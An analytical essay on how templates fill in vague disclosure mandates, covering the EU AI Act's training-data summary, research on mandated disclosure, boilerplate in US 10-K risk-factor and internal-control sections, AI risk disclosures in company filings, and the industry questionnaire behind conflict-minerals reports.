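# How vague disclosure mandates get filled in by templates, and whether the documents help oversight

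## Why disclosure laws leave detail open, and what a template does

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or to give it to a regulator, a buyer or a user. Legislatures have put such duties on lenders, doctors, food companies and chemical plants, and more recently on developers of AI systems. Many of these mandates are vague about what content, or how much detail, an organisation must disclose. In practice, this is usually settled by a template, which is a set of fields or questions that the discloser fills in. A regulator, an industry body, a buyer or a group of researchers may write the template, and whoever writes it decides much of what outsiders learn. It is harder to determine whether the completed documents help anyone oversee the organisations that produce them.

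The EU AI Act requires developers who place general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products) on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This phrase is typically vague. One developer could write a single paragraph saying that the model learned from public web pages, licensed books and conversations with users. Another could list the thousand websites that supplied the most text. A third could name every dataset, with its size, licence and dates of collection. A fourth could publish a searchable index in which novelists could look for their books. The index is arguably more than a summary, but the phrase itself doesn't rule out any of the other three.

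The explanatory passage that accompanies the article clarifies it only a little. *Recital 107*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that passage, states that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It also states that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights while respecting trade secrets. These two aims conflict, since the copyright holder would want the index and the developer would call it a trade secret.

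### Why legislators write vaguely

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, explain that disclosure standards range from general statements to lists of exact items. To write an exact list, a legislator must know in advance which facts will matter and how to express them. They point out that this is easiest when the facts are already common knowledge. Clear cigarette warnings, for example, became easier to write once everybody knew that smoking was dangerous. It is harder when a technology is changing quickly. The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text came in June 2024. A list of required facts from the first draft would have predated ChatGPT by a year and a half.

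Politics matters at least as much. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies eighteen disclosure policies and describes all of them as compromises. Once a disclosure law looks certain to pass, the companies it will cover turn to narrowing its scope. Nutrition labelling in the United States left out restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets, and the first rules on toxic pollution left out power plants and mines. Loose wording is an easy way to settle such a fight, because both sides can vote for it and keep arguing when the regulator writes the details. Disputes over trade secrets are often left to the regulator too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the level of detail in the EU's training-data template as the outcome of a "careful balancing exercise", with different requirements for different kinds of data source.

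Ben-Shahar and Schneider add a less flattering reason, which is that few people oppose disclosure, so few press the drafters on exactly what they want. Disclosure looks cheap because the government spends almost nothing and the costs fall on the party that had been withholding information. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which became the model for later consumer-credit laws, by 92 to 0.

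A vague mandate can produce long documents as well as thin ones. US doctors must tell patients what a reasonable person would want to know before agreeing to treatment, and aspirin alone has more than twenty published side effects, from heartburn to a ruptured stomach wall. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may list them all, while a company that fears its competitors more than its regulator has reason to disclose little.

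### From statute to action

Several people must act before a phrase in a statute changes anything. Legislators pass the law, a regulator issues guidance on what it means, and somebody turns the guidance into a template. The organisation completes the template, and someone reads the completed document and acts on it, for example by buying from a competitor, suing, or opening an investigation. In the EU, the AI Act gave the job of writing a template to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* contains both the guidance and the form. Model developers fill in the form, and a publisher might then read the result and bring a copyright claim.

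Even a regulator's own guidance can fail to meet its disclosure rules. The US Federal Reserve published pamphlets to help lenders comply with its truth-in-lending rules, but the legal scholar Edward Rubin, quoted by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, found that the pamphlets themselves did not comply. Leaving experts to decide what to disclose does not reliably solve the problem either. University and hospital ethics boards given the same research proposal disagree widely about what the researchers should tell their subjects.

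When each organisation writes its own version, the wording varies widely. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the Miranda warning, which US police must give suspects before questioning them, as an example of a highly specific mandate, so fixed that television viewers can recite it. Yet the 638 jurisdictions surveyed used 945 different wordings. These ranged from 21 to 408 words, and a few required some college education to understand.

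### What a template adds and what it takes away

A common form lets readers compare products or institutions, and Fung and colleagues found that disclosure policies standardise content and format for this purpose. A form also saves disclosers money, because their lawyers no longer have to work out afresh what "sufficiently detailed" means. It sets a minimum that everyone knows, and the Commission calls its template a "uniform baseline". Omissions are also easier to spot, because an empty box is more noticeable than a missing paragraph in free text.

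Completeness is the share of a template's fields that the discloser has filled in, whether or not the content is specific or true. Specificity is how far the answers name particular things, such as datasets, dates, amounts, places and test results. A template can be complete without being specific, as in a safety data sheet that Fung and colleagues reproduce. US employers must give workers such sheets on hazardous chemicals, and this one, from the manufacturer DuPont, covers a Teflon product. It gives a percentage and a number for each of four ingredients. For water and hexylene glycol, the number is the standard registry number that identifies a chemical. For the other two, a fluorinated polyurethane and an acrylic copolymer, it is a New Jersey trade-secret number, so a worker or a doctor cannot tell exactly what they are.

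In fields that call for prose, the more common failing is boilerplate, meaning text so general that it could appear unchanged in another organisation's document or in last year's. Templates can encourage this. If a form only asks a company to describe its approach to risk, other companies can copy the first answer that draws no complaint. The template can then be as vague as the statute. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin made this point about the EU's form when it recommended writing a guide to what each field should contain and testing the fields with the people who will use them.

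Forms also draw attention away from what they leave out. Under US pollution law, factories report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they have released into air, water or ground. They need not report toxicity or exposure. According to Fung and colleagues, journalists read the totals as a ranking of danger, and companies set their waste policies by pounds, though a measure of toxicity or exposure would have tracked the health risk better. Some companies appear to have cut their totals on paper by changing how they estimated them. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, similarly warn that a hospital which must disclose some aspects of patient safety may let the undisclosed ones get worse, or turn away high-risk patients. Someone filling in a form is also thinking about the next box, and may never ask what a reader ought to know about this particular product.

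### How organisations come to define the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the best-known account of how the people subject to a vague law end up deciding what it means. *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that her account began with employment. The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining discrimination, so employers had to work out the meaning and measure their own compliance. They responded with visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm as the proper way to comply. Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) describes how judges came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking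 whether they worked. She called this process, in which organisations shape the meaning of the law that is supposed to govern them, the endogeneity of law.

The same thing could happen with disclosure. An industry drafts a form, most companies adopt it, and a regulator with no standard of its own begins to treat a completed form as compliance.

The main objection to Edelman's theory is that a structure built for show can still change what people do. Edelman did not claim that such structures are always empty, but her theory explains how they spread better than it predicts which will matter. In a counterexample from Fung and colleagues, US law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, and some said that signing had made them pay attention to the total for the first time. Edelman's account also relies heavily on judges, and it applies to disclosure only where a court or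 regulator rules on whether a document is good enough.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil ask the more practical question of which disclosure policies work and why. They describe an "action cycle" in which users see the information and make different choices, and disclosers notice and change their practices. This requires the information to become "embedded" in the routines of both. For users, that depends on whether the information is worth having, is available in a usable form when and where they make the decision, and is something they can understand. Safety data sheets do badly on the user's side. One study found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of what the sheets contained, and many workers could neither change jobs nor persuade a manager to change chemicals.

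The three authors rated eight US policies this way. They found three highly effective: corporate financial reporting, mortgage-lending disclosure, and the letter grades that Los Angeles County makes restaurants post in their windows. They found nutrition labels, toxic-pollution reports and workplace chemical sheets moderately effective, and hospital safety reports and plant-closure notices ineffective. The closure notices were ineffective largely because they reach workers sixty days beforehand, when the employer has already decided to close the plant.

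Later research has challenged the evidence that restaurant grades improved health. An earlier study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie had credited the grades with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that the original method showed the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had never changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their result but conceded that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in neighbouring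 counties too. That is hard to accept as the full explanation, since admissions in Los Angeles had been falling from a peak around 1994, four years before the grades.

Ho and colleagues slightly overstate the restaurant study's importance when they call it the cornerstone of *Full Disclosure*. The book's ratings for financial reporting and mortgages rest on other research, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings that inspection scores rose and that diners responded to the grades. Even so, the restaurant case is a poor guide to documents that organisations write about themselves, because in Los Angeles a county inspector decides the grade. Most disclosure policies rely on the discloser's own data, and Fung and colleagues insist that such policies do not work without enforcement.

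### The argument that mandated disclosure mostly fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure is unsound as a technique. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, disclosers assemble and present them, and readers find, understand and use them. Each task is hard, and all three rarely succeed together. Readers face both overload, which is too much information in one document, and accumulation, which is too many documents. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) describes a US mortgage form that a federal agency carefully redesigned and that did well in laboratory tests. At the closing of a real loan, borrowers receive it in a stack of at least fifty forms, easily over a hundred pages. No single agency has the power to reduce the number of forms.

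Critics say the two authors claim too much. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review objected that they ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. The two authors concede that nutrition labelling has been relatively successful, though they doubt how much of the change in diets it caused.

The most relevant disagreement here is over whether expert readers need mandated disclosure. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay for The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that intermediaries who digest complex information for others do not need mandates to do their work. The mortgage-lending data in *Full Disclosure* suggest otherwise. Few borrowers looked at the data, but community groups, economists and bank regulators used them to document racial discrimination in lending and pressed banks to change. It is hard to see how they could have done so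 without figures that the law had forced banks to publish. Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns borrowers, patients and suspects, so it bears less directly on a document meant for a regulator or a government purchasing office, although officials can also receive more paper than they can read.

### Questions for the cases

These disagreements raise several questions about the eight cases that follow, two from US company filings and six from AI documentation. Who wrote the template? If the disclosers did, Edelman's worry applies from the start. Are its fields specific enough that boilerplate can't fill them? Does anyone check the answers? Who reads them, and can they act on what they learn?

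The penalties written into a disclosure law are a weak guide to what happens when someone files a poor report. US labour unions long faced significant fines for missing or false financial reports, but the Department of Labor checked only a small share of the filings and imposed modest penalties. Fung and colleagues note that many reports came in late or incomplete.

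## Risk factors and internal-control reports in US company filings

Companies that sell shares to the American public face a more active enforcer than the labour unions did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, brought 583 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2024 and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). Shareholders can also sue. Each company must file a long annual report, Form 10-K, on its business, finances, legal disputes and management. If strong enforcement were enough to produce specific disclosure, these reports should be specific.

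Two of the duties in the 10-K are vague. Companies must describe the risks they face, and their managers must assess whether the accounting controls work. Companies have met both duties largely with standard text, though the text for each comes from a different source.

### The risk-factor rule

Companies must describe their risks under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. The current text calls for "a discussion of the material factors" that make an investment "speculative or risky" (FindLaw, 2025). "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The rule requires headings and a logical order, but it doesn't list the risks to cover or define how much detail is enough.

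Companies already had to describe risks when they offered new shares or bonds. In 2005 the SEC extended the duty to annual reports, in a section called Item 1A. Paul Atkins supported the change as a commissioner and now chairs the agency. In a February 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing U.S. Capital Markets and State Competition*, he said that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on what keeps management up at night. The section is now, on average, one of the longest in the report.

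The SEC tried to shorten the risk factor section in 2020. The amended rule, which the National Law Review prints in full, discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. Companies that list such risks anyway must put them at the end, under a separate heading. If the section exceeds fifteen pages, the company must also write a summary. Atkins concedes that the changes did little. Some companies may have trimmed their text to get under fifteen pages, but many more kept it and added a summary at the front, and at many large companies the section grew longer.

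### COSO and the internal-control report

The duty to report on internal controls comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. Section 404 requires managers to report each year on whether these controls are "effective", a term the Act does not define. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion.

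The SEC's 2003 rules left most of that job to others by telling managers to use a suitable, recognised framework. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body backed by five US accounting and finance associations, had already published its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992. It divides internal control into five components, which range from the standards senior managers set to checks that procedures still work. The SEC accepted the framework as suitable but did not require it, and almost all US companies adopted it.

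COSO's framework is a template for the assessment, but investors see only a few standard paragraphs, not the assessment. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) reproduces a typical paragraph from an auditor's report for 2004. It cites COSO's criteria and gives the opinion that the company "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting". Another company's auditor could reuse it after changing the date. Readers learn that the auditor was satisfied, but not which controls the auditor tested or whether any came close to failing.

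### How risk factors become standard text

No private body wrote a COSO for risk factors. Companies, their lawyers and their auditors mostly work from what other companies have already filed.

Dyer and colleagues also print a typical risk factor about staff. It says that the company's performance depends on "the continued contributions of its officers and key management", many of whom would be hard to replace, and that losing any of them could harm the business. Almost any employer could file this warning. *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, by the law firm Katten, describes more specific warnings from MongoDB, a database company whose cloud service is called Atlas. MongoDB warned that the number of customers renewing or expanding their contracts could fluctuate, and that customers' use of Atlas could vary with the seasons and for other reasons. A court ruled that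 these warnings were "not mere boilerplate".

MongoDB's text is more specific than the paragraph about key staff, because an investor who reads it at least knows which figure to watch. But without the word "Atlas", it would suit many cloud companies whose revenue depends on usage.

Companies prefer vaguer risk disclosures mainly because they fear lawsuits. When a company forecasts good results and then misses them, shareholders may sue. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts a "safe harbor", or protection from liability, if "meaningful" cautionary language accompanies them. Judges often dismiss claims against protected forecasts early, before the company has to pay to hand over internal documents. Congress did not define "meaningful", although a report accompanying the Act stated that boilerplate would not qualify. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014)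 explains that companies first disclosed risks voluntarily to gain this protection, before the SEC required them to. Item 1A then became the main place for the cautionary language.

The same text therefore has to serve investors, who would benefit most from a short list of the most important risks, and defence lawyers, who want it to include every possible cause of a bad year. A partner at a US law firm, quoted in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), explained that companies include generic risks to make the section "as all-encompassing as possible".

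For that working paper, researchers read more than five hundred judicial opinions on such lawsuits. Judges most often found a company's warnings inadequate because the company had left out a material risk. Judges who found warnings adequate sometimes relied on their familiar wording or their length. One federal court approved text because it was "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", a federal appeals court. In a case against Motorola, the judge noted that the risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Edelman similarly found that judges came to accept familiar corporate structures as evidence of compliance.

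The researchers then analysed 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on the company's warnings. Text at the 75th percentile for length was 7.6 per cent less likely to be ruled inadequate than text at the 25th, and vaguer text was 13.7 per cent less likely to be ruled inadequate than more specific text. Wording that was standard in the company's industry made no significant difference, so the cases in which judges approved copied language may not be typical. The sample is small and contains only companies that shareholders had sued, and the researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The MongoDB ruling shows that a court can also favour specific text. Even so, these results give lawyers little reason to advise clients to write less or be more specific.

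Copying is also easy. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the same researchers that his firm keeps a searchable database of risk factors from past filings, which it uses to help clients draft their own. Law firms publish guidance, such as the *Risk Factors* page in Cooley's interactive drafting guide for companies preparing to sell shares. Lawyers also circulate sample wording for the section's opening paragraph, which presents everything below it as belief and opinion, and any past event as only an example. Precise wording can also be risky, and Katten warns companies about risk factors that misstate how large a risk is.

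### How much of the 10-K is boilerplate

Dyer and colleagues measured boilerplate, repetition and specificity in 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across all companies that year, and as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. They measured specificity by counting references to particular people, places, organisations, times and numbers.

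Over the period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The amount of boilerplate tripled, as did the amount of text repeated from the previous year's report, and the reports became less specific. Changes in company size, complexity, debt and losses did not explain the trend. It also held among companies that were in the sample throughout.

To find out what the new text was about, the researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words into topics by which ones tend to appear together. Of the 150 topics they settled on, text on the fair value of assets (roughly, what they would sell for) grew by about 4,300 words, text on internal control by 2,200 and text on risk factors by 2,100, while no other topic gained as many as 600. The timing fits the new rules, because internal-control text jumped when section 404 reports began in 2004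 and 2005, and risk text jumped in 2005. The researchers also checked 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the US, which did not have to follow these two SEC rules, and found almost no text on internal control or risk factors.

Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for virtually all of the growth in length, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. The three increases add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Medians for separate topics need not add up to the median for the whole, but much of the growth may come from topics that are long in some companies' reports and absent from others. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advises against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a high-level study. The link between the two SEC rules and the text they produced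 is better supported, both by timing and by the foreign comparison.

The researchers also measured the quality of each kind of text. The figures below are medians, and the last row covers all text they did not classify as compliance with a particular disclosure or accounting rule.

| Kind of text | Words in boilerplate sentences | Words in sticky sentences | Specific terms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
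| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 |
| Internal control | 87% | 90% | 26 |
| Text outside the compliance category | 23% | 65% | 54 |

By this measure, risk factors contain only a little more boilerplate than ordinary text. Their weakness is that they contain few specific terms and hardly change from year to year. Internal-control text is almost entirely boilerplate, yet it has nearly twice as many specific terms as risk text, probably because the standard paragraphs are full of proper names and dates, such as COSO, the Treadway Commission, the audit regulator and 31 December. Since every company uses the same names, counting them overstates how much readers learn about a particular company.

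Companies often responded to a new requirement with especially boilerplate-heavy text when the requirement mattered less to them. Internal-control text peaked at a median of 3,900 words in 2006 and then fell to about 2,100, just as the audit regulator began to let auditors combine two reports into one. The same fall occurred among companies that had never reported a control problem, so much of the earlier length probably came from the form of the report and had little to do with the state of companies' controls.

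### Whether investors learn from risk factors

Repetitive text may still tell investors something. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied the new section soon after the SEC created it, by counting words associated with risk. Companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more of the section to the type of risk they faced. The researchers also found that measures of each company's risk and its market value reflected the information. They concluded that the SEC had been right to require the section.

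Kravet and Muslu (2013) found that when companies lengthened their risk disclosures, their share prices became more volatile afterwards and trading volume rose. Longer disclosures may make investors see a company as riskier, as Kravet and Muslu inferred, but a company in trouble is likely to have both more to disclose and a more volatile share price, whether or not anyone reads the disclosure.

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured specificity by using software to count the names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the total by the length of the section. More specific risk factors were associated with stronger market reactions and with analysts who were better able to assess the company's underlying risk. This is the most direct evidence that specific details make a risk section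 more useful, although companies choose how specific to be, and the more forthcoming ones may differ in other ways.

Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) compared market reactions before and after the 2008 financial crisis and found less encouraging evidence. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* summarises their result as showing that the market's response to unexpected risk disclosures had weakened in recent years. Campbell and colleagues may have found favourable results partly because the section was still new, and companies had not yet spent years adding to it and copying from one another.

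These results are compatible because Campbell and colleagues measured how much companies wrote about each kind of risk, while Dyer and colleagues measured how they wrote it. A company that expects lawsuits may write ten paragraphs about litigation while another writes two, and that difference is informative even if a lawyer copied every paragraph. Dyer and colleagues' data support this, because companies with more volatile shares wrote more about risk, and companies with serious control failings wrote more about internal control.

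The studies of market reactions therefore do not show that individual sentences are worth reading. An analyst with software can find a pattern by counting words across thousands of filings, but someone reading one company's risk section learns less and may already know most of it from the share price or the news. The evidence of boilerplate also does not show that the text is useless, because Dyer and colleagues did not measure usefulness, and a sentence repeated from last year may describe a risk the company still faces.

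### What changes in repeated text reveal

Repetition has the accidental benefit of making changes easier to detect. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. It simulated a portfolio that bought shares in companies whose text had changed little and bet against companies whose text had changed a lot. The portfolio earned up to 1.88 per cent a month more than standard models of risk and return would predict. Changes also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits, and changes in the risk-factor section were especially informative.

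Share prices barely moved when the altered reports came out, and the losses followed over later months. Most investors had apparently not compared the documents. The information was public, but readers had to find it among tens of thousands of repeated words.

Prices reacted faster to quarterly reports, in which companies need only describe material changes to their risk factors. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* reports that companies that updated their risk factors had significantly lower share returns around the filing date than companies that did not. The format may explain the faster reaction, since a quarterly update stands alone and readers do not have to compare two long documents to find it.

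*Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* tracked individual risk factors and compared them with option prices. The variance risk premium is, roughly, the extra amount investors pay to insure against swings in a share's price. It was lower at companies that had made larger changes to their risk factors, which suggests that new information about a risk reduced investors' uncertainty, even if the news was bad.

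Almost every company publishes the same favourable paragraphs in its internal-control report, so a company that has to report a "material weakness" (a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts) stands out. A rigid template helps because the one answer that matters is close to a yes or no, and an auditor has often checked it. Risk factors have no such answer. Nobody audits a company's opinion of its competitors, and a lawyer may reword a risk factor for reasons unrelated to the business.

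### What SEC staff ask for

SEC staff review each public company's filings at least once every three years. When they find a problem, they send a comment letter asking the company to explain or revise its text. The letters later become public.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* examines two hundred letters about risk factors from SEC staff to companies. The most frequent complaint was a lack of specificity, consistent with the SEC's guidance. The agency has also urged companies for years to be concise, but its staff mostly asked for more. They asked the company to add a risk factor in 57 letters and to remove one in only 7. In another 40, they asked it to remove qualifying language.

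The researchers also examined which companies received letters, using 33,725 annual observations, of which 1,607 had drawn a letter about risk factors. Companies whose wording was close to their industry's standard were less likely to receive one. The SEC organises its reviewers by industry, so an unusual paragraph may stand out to a reviewer who has just read twenty similar reports. But moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of standardisation lowered the probability of a letter by only about half a per cent, and using wording common across the whole economy did not make a letter less likely. Companies that copy their competitors to avoid the SEC's attention therefore gain very little, although copying also takes little effort.

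An SEC comment letter can influence companies that never received it. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies with no letter of their own changed their risk factors more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of their industry's leader, a close rival or many of their peers. This form of enforcement takes little effort, since one letter can change several companies' reports. The accounting firm with the database of risk factors also stores SEC comments and uses them to estimate how likely a client's draft is to attract a letter.

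### AI as a risk factor

AI is a recent example of a new risk in company filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from the reporting years 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4 per cent to 43 per cent. One in five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed three or more AI-related risks in 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024).

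Of all companies, 26 per cent mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while 7 per cent did the reverse. A bank can be a target of AI-assisted fraud without selling anything that uses AI, so this difference does not necessarily indicate copying.

Two of the researchers then classified by hand 444 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, twenty chosen at random, and twenty that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without presenting it as part of their business. Legal risks came up most, followed by competitive ones. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that the EU AI Act could impose compliance burdens, higher costs and penalties. Many other companies cited the risk of falling behind rivals or the huge investment needed to keep up.

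Companies also wrote about cyberattacks, privacy and the technical limits of AI, but none of the 50 mentioned AI's environmental effects, job losses or dangerous capabilities. Item 105 concerns risks to the company and its investors, so a company may leave these out without breaking the rule. The 10-K is therefore a poor source on how AI might affect everyone else.

The large technology firms tended to attribute harms to outside parties. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties that use AI. When they did mention weaknesses in their own systems, they usually wrote in general or hypothetical terms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in all three groups but did not measure how much, so the finding rests on close reading by people who knew what to look for.

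Their examples of better disclosure are still fairly vague. Cognizant, an IT services company, described the cost of testing AI for security, accuracy and bias. The Blackstone fund admitted that neither it nor the businesses it owns could fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs. Neither named a system, a test or a result, and both passages would probably score badly on the measure that Hope and colleagues used. The rise from 4 to 43 per cent mainly shows how fast corporate legal departments took up the subject, and it gives someone overseeing AI little help in deciding which company to investigate.

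The SEC's staff had already asked companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose risks particular to their own business and have evidence for their claims. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend going further, with targeted rules like those the SEC adopted for cybersecurity in 2023, which require companies to report how they govern and manage the risk. Earlier SEC guidance on cybersecurity had led companies to write more, but researchers still disagree about whether it improved what they wrote.

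### Proposals to change the rules

The SEC's leadership, by contrast, is moving towards fewer requirements. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) invited comments on the regulation by 13 April, aiming to focus it on material information. In his February speech, he offered two ideas for risk factors and chose between them based on the section's purpose.

If the risk factors section is meant to inform investors, the SEC or the companies could publish a shared list of risks that affect nearly everyone, such as new legislation, geopolitical trouble and natural disasters. Each company would refer to the list and write only about its own risks. If the section is mainly a legal defence, the SEC could create a new safe harbor that protects companies from liability for failing to mention the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most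 companies.

The safe harbor deals more directly with the reason companies write so much. A shared list would shorten filings only if lawyers trusted it to protect their clients in court. Otherwise they would probably refer to the list and then repeat it, much as they added summaries after 2020. Lawyers broadly agree that risk sections are too long. One quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Atkins Calls for Leaner Corporate Risk Disclosures* (2026) called overlong sections a "pet peeve" of his entire career. But Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how much a safe harbor would protect companies against SEC enforcement or private lawsuits. AI would be a difficult case because companies could reasonably cut much of what they now write about it, but a company might also treat a failure of its own AI system as part of a trend that affects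 everyone.

The formal proposals that followed the speech left out these ideas and dealt with other parts of the rules. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) describes one from 13 November 2026 that would revise Regulation S-K's rules on executive pay.

An SEC proposal from 19 May 2026 would have a larger effect on internal-control reports. It would raise the threshold for "large accelerated filers", the SEC's class for the biggest companies, from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). All other companies would become "non-accelerated filers", which do not need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026), the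 SEC estimates that this category would grow from 51.9 to 80.7 per cent of companies and that 26.7 per cent of companies would be newly exempt from the audit requirement.

The SEC says it wants to lower compliance costs and get more companies to list on the stock market. Opponents wrote to Atkins in October 2026, arguing that companies stay private because private capital has become so easy to raise, and that lighter disclosure won't persuade them to list. Managers of the newly exempt companies would still have to assess their controls and publish the result, almost certainly in the same standard words, but no outside auditor would have to check their assessment.

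## Conflict minerals: an industry questionnaire behind a legal report

Managers use COSO's framework to judge accounting controls that they run themselves. Another SEC rule concerns the mines that produced the metal in companies' products, and most companies never see those mines. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, required the SEC to make listed companies report on their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) profit from these "conflict minerals", for example by taxing miners for access to the mines. Manufacturers use the metals in solder, capacitors, drill bits and phones, so the duty reached far beyond mining and jewellery.

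Congress hoped that publicity would cut off funding for the conflict. Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company faces no sanction if it discovers that its purchases supported the conflict. It only has to report the fact, and the law leaves any further response to customers and investors.

### What counts as a reasonable inquiry

The SEC adopted its rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2012), in August 2012, and the first reports were due in May 2014. A company must first work out whether any product it makes, or pays others to make, needs one of the four minerals. If so, it must conduct a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" into whether the minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours, or from scrap, and report the result on Form SD ("specialized disclosure"). If it has reason to believe the minerals may have come from the region, and not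 from scrap, it must also investigate their source and attach a longer conflict minerals report.

The rule requires the inquiry to be "reasonably designed" and in good faith, but does not list the steps. The SEC explained that a reasonable inquiry "depends on each issuer's facts and circumstances", as quoted in *Conflict Minerals* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

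The rule's preamble is more helpful. A company does enough if it obtains reasonably reliable statements about which facilities processed its minerals, and the statements show that the minerals came from scrap or from outside the region. It can believe the statements if a recognised industry group has designated the facility "conflict-free" after an independent audit. The SEC required companies to follow a recognised framework for the deeper investigation, as it had for internal controls. Almost all of them chose guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

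### How the spreadsheet travels

The preamble directed attention to smelters and refiners, the plants that turn ore into metal. The DRC alone has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals, and a manufacturer may have about a thousand suppliers. Relatively few smelters connect the mines to the suppliers, and GAO calls these smelters a "choke point".

An industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative, wrote the questionnaire that most companies use to find out which smelters they depend on. Suppliers fill in a spreadsheet, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, stating whether their products contain the four minerals and naming the smelters that processed them. No law requires this, but GAO estimates that 95 per cent of companies filing in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and 93 per cent of those reported using the template.

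Suppose a listed company makes internet routers. Its circuit boards carry tantalum capacitors, so it sends the spreadsheet to the firm that assembles the boards. The assembler doesn't know where the tantalum came from and forwards the spreadsheet to two capacitor makers. They forward it to the firms that sell them tantalum powder, which name five smelters between them. The capacitor makers pass these names back to the assembler, which adds the smelters that processed the metal in its solder and gold plating and returns a list of sixty. The router company combines this with its other suppliers' lists to get two hundred names, then checks them against the industry body's list of smelters that have passed an audit. Perhaps 170 are on it, and some of those buy ore from the DRC or Rwanda.

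The company can now write its filing, which describes the survey, gives the response rate, perhaps attaches the smelter list, and states that some of the company's minerals may have come from the region. The company still can't tell which smelter's tantalum is in which router, because each capacitor maker answered for everything it sells.

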